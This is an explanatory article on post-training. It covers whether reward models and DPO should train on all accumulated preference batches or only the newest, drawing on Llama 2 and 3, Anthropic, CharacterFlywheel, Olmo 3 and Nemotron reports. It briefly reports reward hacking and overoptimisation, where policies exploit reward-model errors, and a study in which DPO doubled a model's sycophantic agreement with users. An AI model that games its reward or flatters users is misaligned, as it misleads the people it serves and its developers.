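# All preference data or only the newest batch: training reward models and DPO over several post-training rounds

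## Preference batches, reward models and DPO

Developers pretrain a language model by fitting a neural network to a very large body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training depends on preference data, records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better.

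Developers usually collect preference data in batches. They train a new model with one batch of comparisons, then have annotators compare the new model's responses to produce the next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran this cycle six times for its Llama 3 models. After a few rounds, the older comparisons are between responses from models the developer has since replaced. Those comparisons were expensive to collect, and most of the reasons people prefer one answer to another still apply months later. But an old model's typical mistakes may no longer be the ones that need correcting.

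The comparisons are mainly used to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, or to train the language model itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers must choose which batches to use for each. Llama 3's developers used every batch for the reward model and mainly the newest ones for DPO. Whether that split makes sense depends on how the two kinds of training work.

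DPO is less central than it was in 2024. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert presents it as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop of many rounds. Developers used DPO or a close variant for several open models in 2025, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the resources for methods that can produce better models.

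### Collecting a batch

A round begins with a language model that can already hold a conversation. Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Sampling from this distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can produce many different responses to the same prompt.

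For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two sampled responses. To make the responses differ more, Meta sampled them from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Meta collected about 1.4 million pairs in weekly batches.

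Llama 3's annotators worked in much the same way, but after choosing, they could also edit the better response or prompt the model to improve it, so some prompts have three ranked responses instead of two. Before training, the developers discarded pairs whose responses the annotators had rated nearly equal and kept those with the two strongest preference grades.

### Training the reward model

A person's choice between two responses is partly a matter of chance. Another annotator might choose differently, and so might the same one on another day. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of each choice:

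$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

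The reward model estimates these hidden scores. Llama 2's developers built theirs from a chat model by replacing the output layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

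Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The chosen response explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and the rejected one says that the sky reflects the ocean. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.731, and the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ (with natural logarithms). If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Training would then push the scores towards the right order more strongly than in the first case.

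Reward models often disagree with human annotators. On held-out comparisons from Meta's helpfulness data, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better" and only 54.7% on pairs in the weakest grade. Much of the error comes from the difficulty of the comparisons, since annotators also agree with one another less often when two responses are similar.

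### Using the reward model

A trained reward model can score far more responses than human annotators can. One common use is rejection sampling. For each prompt, Llama 3's developers sampled 10 to 30 responses, usually from the previous round's best model, and kept the one with the highest score. They then trained on the kept responses by supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given response token by token. They also included synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data in the finetuning data.

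The other use is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Here the policy generates a response during training, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

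The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards odd responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

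### Training the policy by DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. They started from a known result, that the policy which maximises the objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

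The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring responses. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is of little direct use. But one can solve it for the score. For any policy $\pi$, let $\rho_\pi(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, meaning its log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. Then

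$$r(x,y) = \beta \, \rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta \, \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big)$$

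This is the reward-model loss with each score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The same pair about the sky can serve as an example, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the value Llama 3's developers used. The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
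|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −36 | +4 |
| Rejected | −38 | −44 | −6 |

The log-ratios differ by 10, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss is 0.313, as before. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of only 2 would give a loss of 0.313, which is why a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

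The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the policy's log-probabilities were −45 and −53, the log-ratios would be −5 and −15 and the loss would still be 0.313, even though the chosen response had become less likely than at the start. Llama 3's developers guarded against this with an extra term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

DPO and PPO with a reward model can start from the same preference pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared them on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. Llama 3's developers reported the opposite for their large models, where DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following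 instructions. The models and data differ too much for either result to settle which algorithm is better in general. For old batches, the more important difference is which responses the policy trains on. PPO trains the policy on responses it has just generated, so an old comparison can affect it only through the reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on stored responses of any age, and the loss depends on the policy's own probabilities for those responses, so old pairs can affect DPO differently from a reward model.

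### From one batch to the next

Let $\pi_0$ be the first conversational model, before any training on preferences. Annotators compare its responses to produce batch $D_1$, which the developer uses to train $\pi_1$. The developer then deploys $\pi_1$ to the annotators, and the next round begins. In general, $D_k$ contains responses from $\pi_{k-1}$, and round $k$ ends with the policy $\pi_k$.

| Round | Newest batch | Source of its responses | All data so far | New policy |
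|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $D_1$ | $\pi_0$ | $D_1$ | $\pi_1$ |
| 2 | $D_2$ | $\pi_1$ | $D_1, D_2$ | $\pi_2$ |
| 3 | $D_3$ | $\pi_2$ | $D_1, D_2, D_3$ | $\pi_3$ |
| $k$ | $D_k$ | $\pi_{k-1}$ | $D_1, \ldots, D_k$ | $\pi_k$ |

Some research set-ups follow this scheme almost literally. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) studies a three-round DPO loop with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the current policy generates new responses to the training prompts, and a reward model ranks them in place of annotators. Production pipelines follow the scheme less closely. After each round, Llama 3's developers deployed several models, which could differ in training data or strengths (one specialised in code), and paired responses from two of them. In such a case, $\pi_{k-1}$ stands for a small pool of recent models.

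Each batch has its own distribution of responses. $D_1$ contains many of the errors and habits of $\pi_0$, while $D_5$ contains many of those of $\pi_4$. The prompts can also change. Llama 3's developers made theirs more complex as the model improved. Llama 2's developers said they collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because the responses shift, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of responses missing from its training data.

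The terms on-policy and off-policy describe this distance between data and model. A response is on-policy if the policy being trained generated it, and off-policy if another model did. DPO on a stored batch is never strictly on-policy, because the policy starts to differ from the model that generated the responses as soon as training begins, so it is more useful to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. In round 6, responses in $D_6$ come from $\pi_5$ or its close relatives and are nearly on-policy, while those in $D_1$ are usually much further off-policy.

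Small differences between models add up over a long response. The responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens. If a newer policy gives each token of such a response a log-probability 0.07 lower on average, the whole response becomes about 400 million times less likely, although a reader might find the two models' styles hard to tell apart.

New data can also be off-policy if other models wrote the responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts two open recipes. Tülu 3 mixed responses from the model being tuned with responses from other models. Olmo 3 took its chosen responses from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and its rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than where the responses come from.

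In round $k$, the developer can train on cumulative data ($D_1$ to $D_k$ together) or on latest-batch data ($D_k$ alone). If annotators do not cover every skill in every round, "latest" can mean the newest batch for each capability, so that the most recent coding comparisons stay in use even if they are a round older than the rest. The two options are the same in round 1 and differ more with each later round. With batches of equal size, the newest one makes up half of the cumulative data in round 2 and a sixth of it in round 6. The developer can also choose an option in between, such as keeping the last two batches or giving older pairs less weight.

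A developer can choose the preference data for the reward model and DPO separately. Both can use all batches collected so far, both can use only the latest batch $D_k$, or one can use all batches and the other only $D_k$.

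## The Llama 3 rule and the argument for it

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* twice describes Llama 3's rule for dividing the batches, once with the methods and once with the data, and gives a variant in a later chapter on images. The three passages are worded differently, and the differences matter to a developer who wants to follow the rule.

### What the developers wrote

For the reward model, the developers followed Llama 2 and used preference data from every batch available at the time. They discarded pairs with the two weaker of the four preference grades, whatever their age. Where a prompt had three ranked responses, the top one was an edited version that no model had generated from the original prompt, so even the newest batches contained some text that was not on-policy.

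The two passages on DPO don't quite agree. When describing their methods, the developers write that they "primarily" used the most recent batches, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. When describing their data, they write of "only using the latest batches from various capabilities", which seems to exclude any older pairs, though "primarily" allows some. Both passages use the plural "batches", so neither describes DPO on a single batch.

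They can be reconciled if "latest" means the newest batch for each capability, since some of the latest pairs could then be several rounds old. But the developers don't state an age limit or the share of older pairs, so anyone who copies the rule has to choose both. The only reason they give for the rule is that recent pairs better match the distribution of the policy being trained.

The rule for images is more explicit about distance from the policy. Meta added image understanding to Llama 3 through an adapter, a set of extra layers that pass information from an image to the language model, and trained the adapter with DPO as well. For this training, the developers kept recent batches of human comparisons and dropped those that were sufficiently off-policy, for example because the underlying pre-trained model had changed. Whether a batch stays therefore depends on how much the models have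 changed since it was collected, not only on its age. The developers don't mention pruning data this way for the reward model that scored responses about images.

They took other steps to keep the image data close to the policy. Every week they updated the pool of models whose responses annotators compared. They also reused responses that had lost in rejection sampling as the rejected responses in new pairs, since a recent policy had generated them. During DPO, they let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of always freezing it, which improved the results in human evaluations.

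A change of base model probably affected the text data too. Until pre-training was complete, the developers collected non-English comparisons with a multilingual expert, a model they had branched off from the main pre-training run and trained mostly on non-English text. They therefore collected some comparisons before the final base model existed, and under the image rule these would be candidates for removal.

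### How an old pair can still affect the policy

The developers say that each round started from a pre-trained model instead of the previous round's policy. They trained a reward model on top of the pre-trained checkpoint and used it to select responses by rejection sampling. They then finetuned the pre-trained language model on those responses and other data, and ran DPO on the result with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight of 0.2 on the extra term for the chosen response.

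A pair that was no longer used for DPO by round 6 had no direct effect on the round-6 policy, even if it had helped to train an earlier one. It could still affect the policy indirectly, because the reward model had learned from it and was used to select responses for finetuning. Those responses usually came from a policy that older pairs had helped to shape. The pair's prompt could also be reused with a new response. Old human judgements therefore influence the policy mostly through the reward model, so choosing the wrong batches to train the reward model can affect the policy even when DPO uses only new pairs.

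### The missing experiment

The developers publish no experiment that changes only the split, such as training DPO on every batch or the reward model on only the newest one. The quality of the final models doesn't show whether the split helped, because the prompts and finetuning data also changed from round to round. At each stage, the developers also averaged the weights of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings, so a released model may not correspond to any single choice of DPO pairs.

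Convenience may have played a part. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert suggested in 2024 that labs work in rounds mostly for practical reasons. Annotation companies deliver data in batches, and a series of small training runs shows early whether a project is on track. Lambert also quotes a member of the Llama 3 team, who valued the loop's simplicity because people working on coding or mathematics could explore separately and feed their data into the same process. Sending each new batch to DPO and adding it to the reward model's pool is easy when teams work this way, though it may not be the best use of the data.

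### Four premises

The developers' stated reason explains why recent pairs suit DPO, but not why the reward model should also train on older ones. An argument for the full rule needs four premises.

| Premise | Better choice if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Old comparisons still improve the reward model. | Train the reward model on recent batches too. |
| 2. DPO learns better from pairs near the current policy. | Use every batch for DPO too. |
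| 3. Old labels still express what the developer wants. | Relabel old pairs or leave them out of the reward model's data. |
| 4. The latest batches still cover every capability. | Add older pairs to DPO for the missing skills. |

The reward model has to score responses from current models. A comparison between two responses from an earlier model can still help if it teaches something general, such as preferring a program that runs to one that crashes. If old comparisons taught the reward model only to recognise mistakes that no current model makes, keeping them would waste some compute but do little harm. They would do more harm if they made the reward model less accurate on current responses, perhaps because they outnumbered the newer comparisons. Rejection sampling would then select worse responses for training the next policy.

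Dropping old pairs from DPO training makes sense only if they do harm or take up training that the developer could better use on new pairs. Otherwise, old pairs would be worth adding even if the policy learned less from them than from new ones, as long as it learned something. By round 6, training on the newest batch alone would discard most of the comparisons, and Lambert estimated that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data.

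Some evidence suggests that DPO stops benefiting from extra pairs beyond a certain number. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, compares DPO datasets of different sizes. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic-puzzle benchmark rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or made no difference. A mathematics benchmark was still improving at that point. These pairs all came from one procedure, so the result doesn't show whether old pairs are worse than new ones, but it does suggest that a developer with plenty of recent pairs may lose little by leaving out the rest. An anecdote also supports using recent data. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse preference data from one model to train another and failed, although this was on a small data contract.

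The premise about labels is separate from the one about responses, because an old comparison can involve responses much like today's and still have the wrong winner. Suppose a developer asks annotators to prefer thorough answers in the first three rounds and brief ones in the next three. In round 6, half of the cumulative data favours thoroughness, and the reward model learns a compromise the developer never wanted. The policy would be finetuned on responses chosen by that reward model before DPO on the latest batch pushed it towards brevity. Something like this could have happened with Llama 3. In the early rounds, its developers noticed too many emojis and exclamation points in their data and wrote rules to filter or clean such examples. If annotators had preferred the more excited responses in an early batch, a reward model trained on that batch would have kept favouring them.

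Coverage matters most for DPO, which learns preferences only from the pairs it trains on. If the newest batch has no Hindi comparisons, DPO still changes the policy but doesn't train it directly on Hindi preferences, so the policy's Hindi may get worse. The reward model was trained on the older Hindi comparisons, but DPO doesn't use the reward model. The risk is greatest for skills with little data, and general English made up 82% of Llama 3's comparisons. Taking the latest batch from each capability reduces the risk, but it means training on older pairs for any skill annotators haven't covered recently. For those skills, a developer has to weigh coverage against closeness to the current policy.

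### What later recipes kept

Another team at Meta kept much of the 2024 structure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, they deployed a model, collected conversations with it and had annotators compare responses. They then trained reward models and used supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to train a new chat model.

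Nie and colleagues trained their main reward models on "consolidated" preference datasets, which suggests that they pooled comparisons from different periods, though they may not have kept every old batch. For rejection sampling, they rebuilt the dataset for each new version from the most recent user traffic to keep it as close to on-policy as possible. This resembles the Llama 3 split, with recent material for the policy and a broader pool for the reward model. They also revised the questions for annotators in response to user feedback, new features and newly discovered failures, so the pooled judgements could reflect different priorities. Seven of the eight versions they tested on the public increased engagement, but these tests compared whole models and can't isolate the effect of old or new preference data.

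#### DPO on pairs that models label

Many open recipes have no batches of human comparisons to divide. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute, go through supervised finetuning, one DPO stage, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a response is correct. A language model judged the responses for Tülu 3. The developers used about 260,000 pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. In roughly half of them, a larger Qwen model's response automatically counted as better than a smaller one's. A GPT model judged most of the rest.

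*Olmo 3* still had to decide what to do with a preference dataset from the previous generation, OLMo 2. It compared this dataset with several newer ones on a development version of its 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised finetuning only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 dataset | 55.5 |
| New dataset with newer models and a newer judge | 55.4 |
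| The same, with weaker models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Pairs from the large and small Qwen models only | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Replacing the old data with responses from newer and stronger models brought no gain on average. The developers think this was because both responses in a pair were now usually good, which left too little contrast to learn from. Scores rose once they deliberately made the rejected responses worse. The experiment shows that newer pairs aren't automatically better for DPO, but it doesn't test the Llama 3 rule, because the developers changed how strong the responding models were rather than how close they were to the policy.

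New labels can also fail to express what a developer wants. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the effect persisted through reinforcement learning. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone produced more sycophancy than DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone. No annotator had asked for more agreement, and the pairs were new, so the problem here was how the developers made the pairs, not how old they were.

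Preference drift is much less of a concern when labels record correctness rather than judgements of style, because a correct answer normally stays correct. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that handles text, images and video, NVIDIA kept a DPO step before several stages of reinforcement learning. The developers generated candidate responses to visual tasks and labelled them by whether the outcome was correct. The responses can still become off-policy, even if their labels remain correct.

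#### Online reinforcement learning

Other recipes rely mostly on online reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on responses it has recently generated. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a new order of training, with light supervised finetuning first, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality. Meta had found that supervised finetuning and DPO could over-constrain a model and limit exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta does not specify in the announcement which preference batches it used for the final DPO stage.

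In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon post-trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters without commissioning new human annotation. In the last of eight stages, they used reinforcement learning with an openly available reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses and not on a fixed dataset. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, but didn't use its responses or labels in this stage. The model's win rate rose during the stage from 83.1% to 89.1% on a benchmark of hard prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are relative to the model before this stage, so they don't show how DPO would have done.

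Llama 3's developers had to choose preference data for both the reward model and DPO. Online reinforcement learning removes the second choice because the policy no longer needs stored pairs. The reward model still needs comparisons, and its gaps can limit what the policy learns. Chang and colleagues left out instruction-following and agentic prompts at this stage because their reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. When they tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied public preference dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

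NVIDIA's recent models similarly train the reward model on pooled comparisons and the policy on its own current responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model, a language model that compares responses by writing out a judgement, and trained it with the methods of HelpSteer3. The policy produced several responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared every pair of them. The prompts came from HelpSteer3, from another public collection of human preferences, and from a synthetic safety dataset. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this kind of preference training is the last of three reinforcement learning stages, after general tasks with checkable answers and longer software-engineering tasks.

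Coverage remains a problem with online training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training different skills in separate stages, as NVIDIA had done previously, often made some capabilities worse. NVIDIA switched to training on all the tasks in one run, which it found more stable and less prone to reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing what the developer intended. Nemotron 3 Super still has a separate stage for software engineering, because those responses take much longer to generate.

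The most recent of these reports, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), comes close to the cumulative half of the Llama 3 rule. To train a teacher model with better chat abilities, NVIDIA used a data blend similar to Nemotron 3 Ultra's and added newly collected preference data. It trained the policy by reinforcement learning with a generative reward model, which compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, another company's model. The policy's responses are always current, but the preference data and the fixed responses can be older.

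## Reward models trained on every batch in practice

Developers pooled old and new comparisons to train reward models well before Llama 3. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI repeatedly sent large batches of comparisons to annotators and retrained their models on everything collected so far. Developers later pooled comparisons for an early Anthropic assistant, Llama 2, and the CharacterFlywheel models behind Meta's AI characters, and they reported enough detail to examine whether the old comparisons still help. Their results show that a reward model needs new comparisons, but none of them tested one trained on the new comparisons alone.

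### Why reward models need new comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. These comparisons are part of HH-RLHF, the dataset Chang and colleagues took their prompts from. The helpfulness data came in three sets, and Anthropic trained the final reward model on all of them.

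| Set | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection-sampled | The best of several responses from the starting model (usually 16), chosen by a reward model trained on the base set | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

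Bai and colleagues wanted the online set because the earlier data contained too few very good responses. Their reward models were less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. Such pairs were rare, and good responses are also harder to tell apart.

Another of their experiments shows how this can distort policy training. They split the base and rejection-sampled data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two gave similar scores until a policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This is a sign of overoptimisation, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while the quality of its responses stalls or falls.

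Bai and colleagues used their best policies to generate responses for the next comparisons, because a policy trained to earn high scores produces the kind of responses the data lacked. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

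The final reward model was least accurate on the online set, even though it had trained on pairs of the same kind. Bai and colleagues think this is because better responses are harder to tell apart. The mix of data may also have contributed, since online pairs made up only 19% of the helpfulness comparisons.

*Llama 2* doesn't report how much a reward model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar responses, but its tests of other reward models give a rough idea. Two public reward models that had never trained on Llama 2's responses agreed with the annotators on 52.8% and 53.8% of Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's own model agreed on 63.2%. The public model from the Open Assistant project reached 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so it wasn't simply a poor reward model. But the public models used smaller networks, and Meta's comparisons may have been harder, so the unfamiliar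 responses probably explain only part of the gap.

CharacterFlywheel measured the drop more directly. In late 2024, Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the batches collected so far, and tested each model on all four batches. Each batch had static comparisons, which annotators made on fixed conversations, and interactive comparisons, which they made while chatting with the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on static comparisons except in the last column.

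| Newest batch in training | September | October | November | December | December, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 66.9 |

The September reward model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% on a batch from less than four weeks later. Training on a new batch recovered most of the lost accuracy. The reward model's accuracy on the December batch rose by 12.3 points for both static and interactive comparisons after it was trained on December data.

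The batches may have differed in more than the models' responses. Nie and colleagues say they kept their annotation guidelines largely the same but adjusted them after noticing too many emojis in version 12, which they released in late November. Some December comparisons may therefore follow slightly different instructions. Training and test pairs from the same batch also had other things in common, such as the topics users were raising at the time.

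The value of new comparisons also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared policies whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons with policies whose reward model had seen only the original model's responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the policy with the updated reward model 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a particular style, the original comparisons worked about as well. The researchers suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

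### What the old comparisons add

The CharacterFlywheel results also show that adding new batches didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy on old ones. After three more batches, accuracy on September's static comparisons had risen slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%, and on its interactive comparisons from 60.8% to 64.4%. Nie and colleagues consider these gains too small to matter and conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. They attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their stable guidelines.

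How well older batches prepare the reward model for newer responses matters more to a developer deciding what to keep, because the model will mostly score new responses. Before training on any December data, the November reward model was right on 61.9% of December's static comparisons and 54.6% of the interactive ones. It had therefore learned a little about the newer responses from the older batches. Most of that seems to have come from the November batch. Adding October's data lowered accuracy on December's static comparisons by 2 points, while adding November's raised it by 6.4. Recent comparisons may help more with new responses than older ones do, but the November batch could also have been larger, or closer to December's for some other reason.

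Nie and colleagues don't report a reward model trained on the December batch alone, so these figures don't show whether the old batches still helped once December's data was available. If such a model had also scored about 74% on December's static comparisons, the older batches would have added nothing to accuracy on new responses. A score of 70% would have meant that they raised accuracy by about four points, and a score of 77% that they lowered it.

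A real difference of a few points between cumulative and latest-batch data is also easy to miss if each test pair has only one label. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and trained reward models on different versions of the labels. When they tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy was about 59% before training and 59–60% after. When they tested only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

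#### Old and new data in equal amounts

An experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to testing the value of old data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets, so both had about the same amount of data. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers chatted with the policies and chose between their responses, and they clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

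Replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones therefore helped, and the later sets did more than make the dataset larger. But both reward models trained on old comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 15,000 old comparisons in the mixture were still useful. Testing this would have required a third reward model trained only on online data, and Bai and colleagues had only half of the 44,000 online comparisons needed to match the size of the other two training sets.

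Other differences may also have favoured the mixture. Bai and colleagues took some of their reinforcement learning prompts from the comparison data, so the two policies were trained on different prompts. They also think their crowdworkers' judgements probably improved during the project, so newer labels may have been more reliable whichever model had written the responses.

#### The cost of a smaller dataset

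A developer who drops old batches has fewer comparisons left to train on. On their base and rejection-sampled helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $D$ and the number of parameters $P$ in the reward model:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. Cutting Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 22,000 online ones would lose about 2.5 points, assuming every comparison is equally informative. Training on only the latest batch would be better only if that batch's closeness to current responses made up for the loss. It might do so, since CharacterFlywheel's reward models gained 12 points from one new batch, but those models were also trained on the older data.

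The loss from dropping old batches also shrinks as the newest batch becomes a larger share of the total, and in this formula it depends only on that share. A developer who keeps only the newest batch would lose about one point if that batch is half of the total and about 4.5 points if it is a twentieth.

#### Comparisons from other models

Llama 2's developers trained their reward models on public preference data, which was much further from their policy than an old batch of their own data would be. It contained about 1.5 million comparisons, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They started with this data and kept using it after they had enough of their own. According to *Llama 2*, they observed no negative transfer, meaning that the outside comparisons didn't make the reward model worse at judging Llama 2's responses. They hoped the variety would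 help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the policy to exploit.

Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and found that mixing in 10% helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. The model would probably have learned less about choosing between two acceptable answers from safety comparisons alone.

If comparisons between other models' responses do no harm, comparisons between an earlier Llama 2 model's responses probably won't either, so keeping old batches is fairly safe, at least while annotators' preferences stay the same. But the developers give no figures for the public data's effect on the helpfulness reward model, and data that does no harm may still not improve the model.

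Anthropic's results with smaller policies also suggest that comparisons of one model's responses can help train another. Almost all of the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, but policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when Bai and colleagues trained them against the resulting reward models. The smaller policies' training was less stable, probably because the reward models had been trained on few responses like theirs.

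*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports a reward model trained without the older data. In each round, the reward model learns from comparisons between the updated policy's responses and the previous policy's, normally along with preference data from the first round. Without the first-round data, the reward model performed slightly worse, while the policy was less affected. This modestly supports keeping old data, but a reward model had labelled the first-round pairs, and the result may differ for human comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares rules for combining data from several rounds, though in a simulation.

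### The balance between old and new

Old comparisons can outweigh new ones only if there are enough of them. Llama 2's 14 batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta added annotators and they became more efficient. The first seven batches made up 20% of the final total and the last three 45%. With batches of equal size, those shares would have been 50% and 21%. Cumulative training on Llama 2's data therefore favoured recent comparisons without explicit weighting. At Anthropic, the online set was the smallest of the three datasets, so pooling favoured the older data.

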